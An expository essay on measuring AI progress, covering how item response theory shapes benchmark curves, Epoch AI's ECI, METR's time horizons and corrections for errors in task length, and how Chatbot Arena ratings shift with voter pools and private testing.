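Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and the mix affects how progress looks. The table gives expected scores on three tests for nine releases, with ability rising by one unit per release. Every question has a discrimination of 2. In one test, all questions have a difficulty of 0. In another, difficulties are spread evenly from −4 to 4, and in the last, half the questions are at −3 and half at 3.

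| θ | All at 0 | Evenly spread | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| −3 | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| −2 | 2% | 28% | 44% |
| −1 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 61% | 51% |
| 2 | 98% | 72% | 56% |
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 93% | 94% |

With all the questions at one difficulty, two releases account for 76 of the 100 points, which looks like a sudden jump. Evenly spread questions produce an almost straight line, with gains of 10 or 11 points per release. The two clusters produce two surges of 19 points per release, separated by four releases that gain only 12 points in total. A forecaster who saw only the last column might conclude that progress surged, stalled and surged again, although its pace was constant.

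Spreading the questions over a wider range of difficulty trades precision for range and also lowers the discrimination of the benchmark as a whole. Each question has a discrimination of 2, but the evenly spread test gains 11 points per unit of ability around its midpoint, the same as a single logistic curve with a discrimination of 0.44.

No single logistic curve fits the two-cluster test, because a logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where this test's score curve is flat. With the results for each question, a tester can estimate the questions' difficulties and plot them. Scores will stall where the plot has gaps and rise quickly where it has clusters.

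### How the ECI is built

Ho and colleagues applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, giving each one difficulty value and one discrimination value, or slope. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent setups, and others from outside sources, which often do not. They left out models with three or fewer scores. When a model had several results on one benchmark, they kept the highest, which favours models that testers have tried in more ways.

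The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume a trend over time.

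The resulting frontier series rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65). On the published index, this is roughly 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale. The rate does not depend on a handful of benchmarks, since 95% of the estimates from 100 random selections of benchmarks fell between 0.43 and 0.64. It depends more on the period covered. The main analysis starts in 2023, and adding the sparse earlier data lowers the rate to 0.42.

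The index could also mislead if developers train for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from other benchmarks. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large.

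Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are less reliable, and Ho and colleagues think they are probably too high. Most models score near zero on a new benchmark, where the curve is almost flat. A score of 2% puts the benchmark 3.9 units above the model if the slope is 1 but only 1.9 units above if the slope is 2. Scores near zero contain little information about the slope, and if the fitted slope is too shallow, the estimated difficulty is too high.

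Such estimates change once stronger models reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI value can shift even when its own scores have not, because the index fits all its parameters together. A forecaster should calculate every change in a frontier series from one version of the index, since subtracting a value published last year from one published today mixes progress with revisions to the estimates.

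The original paper's error bars for capabilities and difficulties show how far an estimate can move before the fit becomes 5% worse, so they are not confidence intervals. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model and allows direct comparisons between models.

### Fitting individual questions

The ECI uses whole benchmarks, so it can include tests whose individual answers nobody has published. But its weights therefore depend on how test makers group their questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the halves together would get twice the weight of the original, even though no answer had changed.

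A question-level fit avoids this problem, but it can rank models differently from their accuracy. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can receive different capabilities if they fail on questions with different discriminations. Suppose a test has ten questions of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with 0.5. One model solves only the five high-discrimination questions, and another solves only the five low-discrimination ones. Both score 50%, but the two-parameter model estimates their capabilities at about +0.9 and −0.9. Whether that gap is real depends on whether the high-discrimination questions measure the intended skill or some quirk that many models share.

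Question-level fits are also harder to compute. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, describe the usual methods as slow and numerically unstable. They developed a faster method and applied it to MATH-500 and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard to test what the questions have in common. A single general capability predicted held-out answers well, with an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a random wrong one. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised the AUC to 0.95. Even then, models got some pairs of questions both right or both wrong more often than the fit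 predicted. IRT does not account for such links, so its error bars are too narrow.

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in scores by source. Differences between the people and organisations that submitted models accounted for about 9% of it, and model architecture for 4%. Part of that 9% reflects real differences in training data and methods, so it is not all error.

Re-ranking the models by general capability and adjusting for these influences produced an order that had a correlation of 0.86 with the old one. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%, and a frontier series uses those top positions. The ECI's frontier is probably more stable, though, because the leaderboard contains many slightly altered copies of the same open models, and near-identical models are easy to reorder.

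### Whether one number is enough

The ECI assumes that a single number describes a model, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the assumption on a leaderboard whose operator runs every model the same way. Zhu applied a standard statistical rule to 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks and found only one common factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share.

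A second test, in which Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other benchmarks in the set, gave a different answer. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best. With tree-based methods, which fitted worse, the average predicted better than the three factors.

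One number therefore ranks models well across several years, but it is a weaker guide to the change from one release to the next. Zhu found that the main factor closely tracks release date, so benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. That shared trend adds much less to the difference between two models released a month apart, so their strengths in particular areas matter more. The apparent size of a jump then depends on the choice of tests. If a new model gains one unit in coding and nothing elsewhere, its index rises by about 0.2 when coding tests make up a fifth of the evidence and by about 0.5 when they make up half.

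Rating each model on several scales would solve this if there were enough data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than a single scale does. Part of that advantage probably comes from including human test-takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated fits disagreed about what the four scales were until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a product line tends to improve on the last. Assuming steady improvement pulls poorly measured releases towards the trend, which is a problem in a series meant to reveal jumps.

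A reasonable compromise for estimating volatility is to keep the single index and also recalculate it leaving out one group of benchmarks at a time. A jump that disappears when the coding tests are left out, for example, is a jump in coding.

### The missing unit

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the scores determine only the order of the models, and that the distances between them come from the assumed curve.

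A change of variable shows the problem. Define a new capability scale as e^θ, and convert every difficulty in the same way, from b to e^b. The two-parameter formula becomes:

chance of a correct answer = (e^θ)^α / ((e^θ)^α + (e^b)^α)

This is the old formula in different notation, so it predicts the same scores. But seven releases that were one unit apart on the old scale now have values that rise by a factor of 2.7 each time, and the last gain is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Benchmark results therefore can't show whether progress was really steady or exponential.

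Requiring a logistic curve for every benchmark rules out the second scale, but the data give little reason to prefer that curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The choice of curve can change which of two gains is larger. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on one benchmark. The second gain is smaller than the first on the straight line (20 points against 25) but larger on the logistic curve (1.8 units against 1.1).

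The objection is stronger if benchmarks can have curves of different shapes. Designers aim new tests at the models available at the time, so the curves may change as the models do. The index could then rise steadily even while progress slows down or speeds up.

The best reply is that the assumption of equal units is partly testable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, explains that people remember a question they have already seen, so an examiner cannot observe a person's chance of success on it. A tester can put the same question to an AI model hundreds of times and measure that chance directly. If success depends only on θ − b, the measured chances must follow certain patterns, whatever the shape of the curve. For three models and three questions:

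if θ₁ − b₂ > θ₂ − b₁ and θ₂ − b₃ > θ₃ − b₂, then θ₁ − b₃ > θ₃ − b₁

Adding the two conditions and cancelling the repeated terms gives the conclusion. Each inequality compares two measured success rates, so the tester can check it without assuming a logistic curve. If such patterns hold across many models and questions, the data support a scale with equal units, but if they fail, no rising curve can produce one.

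This reply supports the Rasch model more than the ECI. When questions or benchmarks differ in discrimination, a one-unit gain in capability raises the log-odds of success more on some than on others. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter concludes that the two-parameter scale has equal units only by stipulation. Even a successful test would show only that the questions measure some quantity, which might be memorisation.

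Agreement with outside measures also supports the capability scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their scale and the logarithm of the time horizon, which measures difficulty by task length. The line explained 85% of the variation in models held back from the fit, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. But this fit makes the time horizon itself an exponential function of the capability score, so the match does not establish which of the two measures has equal units. Both measures also come from test scores and logistic curves.

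Sales data are more independent. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built a one-factor IRT scale and combined it with weekly sales from a marketplace where software developers can switch models easily. In their demand model, an ageing model loses revenue share at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability times the growth in rivals' capability. This formula matched the average rate of loss across 12 kinds of use, including in data not used to fit it. Equal steps on the scale therefore seem to have roughly equal effects on these buyers' choices, though they may not represent equal amounts of intelligence.

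### Which jumps survive a change of curve

Changing the scale without reordering its values keeps the models in the same order. It also keeps a jump from A to D larger than a jump from B to C, if B and C lie between A and D. Other comparisons between jumps are only guaranteed to hold if there is a limit on how unevenly the new scale stretches the old one. If it stretches a unit at most k times as much in one place as in another, a jump more than k times the size of another will remain larger.

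Comparisons across many years usually fail this test. In the longer history that Ho and colleagues fitted, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, although many users felt that the earlier step was larger. The order would reverse on a scale where units near GPT-3 were 1.7 times as large as units near GPT-5. The exponential scale above makes units near GPT-5 five times as large as units near GPT-3, so a 1.7-fold difference the other way is not far-fetched. The estimate for GPT-3 also rests on few scores.

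Comparisons between neighbouring releases are safer. Suppose a frontier series gains 0.14 units a quarter for a year and then jumps by 0.42. The five changes cover about one unit, and the exponential scale stretches units 2.7-fold over that range. Because the jump is three times the usual change, it remains the largest of the five both on that scale and on one that shrinks units at the same rate. A jump of only twice the usual size might not remain the largest on both.

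A forecaster can apply this check by refitting the index with several curves, such as the logistic and the clipped straight line, and comparing each large change with those in the year or so before it. A single volatility figure for the whole history needs more caution, because it depends on an index unit being the same size in 2020 and 2026.

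## Correcting time horizons for errors in task length

The time horizon measures AI capability in a familiar unit, human working time, rather than on an abstract scale. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it for the research non-profit METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). But human working time also has to be measured, and errors in those measurements carry over into every horizon.

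### From human times to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of METR's test suite in use for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, grouped by similarity into about 80 families. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from one second to 30 hours.

METR first finds the length of each task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. Some tasks have no reliable timing, so an expert estimates their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks without valid timings at 29%.

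The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% instead gives:

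80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.6. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would have been 3 hours. The parameters h and β determine the whole curve, so the two horizons are not independent measurements. As METR explained in January 2026, a model that gets better at tasks it solves 20% of the time can get a lower 80% horizon.

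A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the intervals leave out

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from those families and runs from those tasks, and refits the curve to get a new time horizon. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the horizons as the interval.

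For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes its width to the task suite being nearly saturated. The suite has few tasks longer than 12 hours, so there is little evidence of where the model's success rate falls below half.

Even this wide interval does not account for error in the task lengths. The bootstrap resamples the tasks but treats each task's recorded length as exact.

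The intervals are also a poor guide to the difference between two models, because METR draws separate samples for each model even though the models attempt the same tasks. A tester can judge a jump better by using the same resampled tasks for both models and calculating the ratio of their horizons in each resample. Some of the error then cancels, as it does in paired comparisons of ordinary scores.

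### How errors in length flatten the curve

In March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within about 3 times a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within 4 times. A task estimated at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. On the logarithmic scale, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for an expert estimate. Averaging four timings halves the standard deviation of their errors to 0.39, which puts 80% of the averages within about 1.6 times the true length.

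Statisticians call this problem errors in variables. Ordinary regression allows for random error in the outcome, here success or failure, but assumes that the explanatory variable, here human time, is exact. When it isn't, the fitted slope is usually too flat. For a straight line with independent errors:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

In a linear regression, errors in log task length shrink the fitted slope to V/(V + E) of the true slope, where V is the variance of the true log lengths and E is the variance of the errors. If the true log lengths have a standard deviation of 2, the fitted slope is 96% of the true slope with four timings per task and 78% with estimates alone. A logistic curve flattens in a similar way, but the formula is not exact for it.

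The slope flattens because the longest recorded task lengths tend to be overestimates. If the typical task in this example takes an hour, the best guess for the true length of a task estimated at 16 hours is about 9 hours. Models succeed on such tasks more often than they would on true 16-hour tasks, so the success rate seems to fall more slowly with task length than it really does.

A flatter curve raises the horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly constrain its curve where the success rate is above 50%. From there, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. For a weak model, the data mainly constrain the curve below 50%, so flattening it lowers the horizon.

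A mistake in METR's own analysis tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included regularization, a penalty that in this case discouraged steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### How a better record can lower a horizon

METR showed how sensitive the fit is by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

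Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible, so even a few flatten the fitted curve. Once METR removed these failures, a steeper curve fitted best. The published horizons imply a 2% chance of failing a one-minute task under the original curve and about 0.3% under the steeper one. The two curves cross at about five and a half hours, at a success rate of roughly 60%. Beyond that point, the steeper curve falls faster, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

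METR tried several other curves that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and another gave all models the same slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The shared slope gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit, which suggests that a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

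### Adding noise to remove it

No one can remove the errors from the recorded lengths, but anyone can add more. A method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses this fact. METR multiplied the recorded lengths by extra random errors and refitted the curve to 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level. It then fitted a trend to the horizons and extended it backwards to the point with no noise:

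horizon = recorded horizon × e^(cλ)

Here λ is the added error variance as a multiple of the error variance already in the recorded task lengths, and c is how strongly the horizon responds to λ. The lengths are as recorded at λ = 0, their error variance doubles at λ = 1, and it falls to zero at λ = −1. For Opus 4.6, c was about 0.45. Doubling the error variance would raise its horizon from 12 hours to about 19, and removing the error would lower it to 7.6.

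SIMEX's weakness is that it extends a trend into a region without data. Results varied greatly even within the simulated range, where adding as much noise as METR thought was already present raised Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR concluded that correcting for errors in task length could reduce the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons would probably rise by about 20%.

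The correction also made different curves agree more closely. These are the results for Opus 4.6, with the uncorrected values worked out from the published percentage changes:

| Curve | 50% horizon before SIMEX | 50% horizon after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with a 99.5% cap on success | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull, a curve used in survival studies | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
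| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The shared-slope horizon barely changed, probably because the shared slope depends less on the longest and most uncertain tasks. A tester who can't run SIMEX can therefore get much of its benefit by giving all models the same slope.

METR also ran a simpler check, reducing every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8. Recent 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of the longest task lengths can't be the main reason for the high readings.

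SIMEX made little difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, errors in task length inflated the horizons only at the end of the series, which made progress seem to speed up more than it did.

### A leap that depends on five tasks

Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 2.4 times Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours. If horizons double every four months, the expected rise over that period is only 1.5-fold, so the release looked like a jump.

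METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by at most 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The increase over Opus 4.5 shrank to about 1.4-fold, which is close to the trend.

Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes five of them, all public. Opus 4.5's success rates on four of these were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of those four and 86% on the other.

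Opus 4.6's improvement on the RE-Bench tasks was probably real and not the result of leaked answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. But RE-Bench tasks involve optimization, such as making a program run faster, which Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at, so the improvement is weak evidence of a jump in software work generally.

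### Minutes that don't measure difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve (a spline) and estimated each task's difficulty with IRT.

Difficulty rose roughly in line with the log of task length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

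The flat stretch can create a jump in the horizon even when ability grows steadily. Suppose each release in a series adds one unit of ability, which usually doubles the horizon. Between 2 and 30 minutes, though, a doubling takes only a tenth of a unit. If one model has a 2-minute horizon, its successor crosses that stretch with about 0.4 units of its gain, and the remaining 0.6 takes it to about 46 minutes. The horizon rises 23-fold in one release, though ability grew at its usual pace.

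Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the fit. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a shared-slope version of METR's curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

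They also allowed for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so extra attempts add less information than independent ones would.

METR's chart was a more accurate record of ability than of time. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The straight-line assumption had left out the flat stretch, so the points were placed roughly correctly relative to one another, but some of the labels in minutes were wrong. A forecaster estimating volatility should use the ability scale, because converting it to minutes with the more accurate curve would magnify small gains in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate, so timing errors may account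 for part of that stretch.

### Beyond 16 hours

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Only five of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had measured human times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

On 20 November, METR extended the range with a new suite that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the original chart, it doubled about every four months.

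A 40-hour time horizon is better supported on the new suite than it would have been on the old one, which had no tasks of that length. But Faisal notes that most human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If they are as noisy as the estimates METR studied in March, many of the tasks recorded at 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Adding tasks averages out independent errors but can't correct a shared tendency to overestimate or underestimate long projects.

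Difficulty may also stop rising steadily with human time on these longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks based on a straight-line model would not reveal another flat stretch. Kinniment and colleagues include diagnostics for the time horizon and model a separate index, MCI. Plotting estimated difficulty against human time would be the most direct way to check the new range.

The update also added open-ended tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of a working week applies to tasks whose results a program can check, and the same model may have a far shorter horizon on other work.

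### Levels, growth and false jumps

Horizons can be badly wrong while the estimated rate of growth is nearly right. If every recorded length is too long by a factor of k, every horizon is too long by the same factor:

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂ k

The last term is the same for every model, so it cancels in the difference between one release and the next. For example, a 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it shifts the date when the trend reaches any given length by a little over four months but doesn't change the slope.

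In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long humans take to complete tasks through to METR's time horizons and their trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

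Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 8. The two who finished have a geometric mean time of 2.8 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 8 hours each, the geometric mean for all four is at least 4.8 hours.

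This correction and SIMEX work in opposite directions. Reducing a horizon by 30% and then raising it by 28–47% leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher than before. This calculation is rough because the two corrections may overlap, but it shows why the SIMEX result alone doesn't prove the published horizons are too high.

Errors that depend on task length can distort the measured growth rate. Suppose the recorded lengths of one-hour tasks are right, but tasks recorded as 40 hours really take 20. Progress from 1 to 40 hours looks like 5.3 doublings when it was only 4.3, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.4. The opposite error is possible if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the available data and asked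 METR for the information needed.

The shape of the trend is uncertain for another reason. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

A false jump requires an error that changes suddenly between two releases. The table separates such errors from those that affect only the level or the growth rate:

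| Source of error | Effect on horizons | Effect on apparent progress |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths wrong by the same factor | All horizons shift by that factor | None |
| Errors that grow with task length | The newest horizons shift most | The doubling time is wrong |
| Random errors in length, or a penalty on steep slopes | Horizons near the end of the suite rise | Recent growth looks too fast |
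| A few tasks that suit one model | That model's horizon rises | A narrow gain looks like a general jump |
| A range where difficulty is flat | A small gain in ability adds many minutes | Ordinary progress can look like a jump |
| A new suite or corrected method used only for later models | Later horizons shift together | The series makes a single false step |

METR or an outside analyst can avoid the last problem by refitting every model with the same tasks and method. A change in the mix of tasks along the scale is harder to remove, and some critics blame such a change for the apparent acceleration of 2024. For the remaining false jumps, the most useful checks are to fit one slope to all models and to leave out one task family at a time. Both checks made Opus 4.6's jump smaller, since the shared slope reduced its horizon to 8.4 hours and leaving out the public tasks reduced it to 7.2 hours.

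## Reading changes in human-preference leaderboards

On a human-preference leaderboard, people vote for the answer they prefer, so no answer key or human working times are needed. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 at the research organisation LMSYS and now belongs to the company Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and then sees the models' names.

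### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking players by their wins and losses. If R is a model's rating, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Rasch model from item response theory with an opponent in place of the question. A tie counts as half a win for each side. As *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. Smaller leads mean less than they may seem to:

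| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The error in a rating shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength whose ratings are well known, the standard error is roughly:

s ≈ 347 / √n points

When a model wins half its contests, the standard error of its Elo rating is 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6.3 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. Uneven contests are less informative, so a model that wins 91% of its contests needs about three times as many votes for the same precision.

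*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, includes an example based on votes from 2025. Grok 4 ranked third of ten models with a rating of 1093, but its 95% interval ran from 1078 to 1108. To show this uncertainty, Arena now reports a range of ranks for each model. The best rank assumes that the only rivals ahead are those whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own, while the worst assumes that every rival whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own is ahead. By this method, Grok 4 could have been anywhere from second to eighth.

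### Why ratings move when models don't

As with the ECI, the operators fix the scale by convention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena set the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114.

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, new opponents would make the estimated gaps more precise without shifting them systematically. But AI models have different strengths, and a single rating can't represent them all. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a cycle in Arena's votes on image tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. No three ratings can fit those results, so the fitted ratings are a compromise that depends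 on how often voters compare each pair.

Changing the pool of models can reorder those that remain. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential of 64 models from a set of Arena votes. Only 6% of the votes involved that model, but 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places.

A change in prompts has a similar effect. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Suppose two models are equally good in English, but one wins 70% of the contests in other languages. The shift in prompts alone would widen that model's lead from 33 rating points to 61. If the operators had retired it before the shift, its rating would have missed most of that gain. Singh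 and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people now judge models more strictly. If voters become equally strict about both answers, the better one still wins, but the ratings shift if the number of ties changes. A model that wins 70% of decisive votes leads by 147 points if there are no ties and by 115 if a fifth of all votes are ties.

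According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats with one model that it had turned into contests between two. These votes are all decisive, and the prompts tend to be longer and harder. The votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases but warned that adding votes from the previous months might shift scores slightly, which would be a setup effect in a progress series.

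### Publishing the best of several variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes only the best score. Each score contains some luck, and the developer has picked the luckiest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain is:

| Variants tested | Expected gain from luck | With 3,000 votes per variant |
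|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 s | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 s | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 s | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 s | 14 points |

Usually some variants really are better than others. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten scores will be about 1.54 × √(σ² + s²) above the average. The real share of that lead is σ² / (σ² + s²), and the rest is luck. With σ at 10 points and s at 6.3, the best score is about 18 points above the average, of which about 13 are real and 5 are luck.

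The luck averages out as new votes come in, while the real improvement remains. If the site combines 3,000 test votes with 3,000 post-release votes, half of the luck remains. A privately tested model's rating should therefore tend to fall by a few points after its debut, and a series of debut ratings would keep the whole error.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

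"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the benefit of multiple entries by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Based on the published intervals, the first gap is about 1.1 standard errors and the second about 2.2. A gap the size of the one between the identical copies is therefore ordinary chance variation, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a developer who could publish the higher score would still benefit from it.

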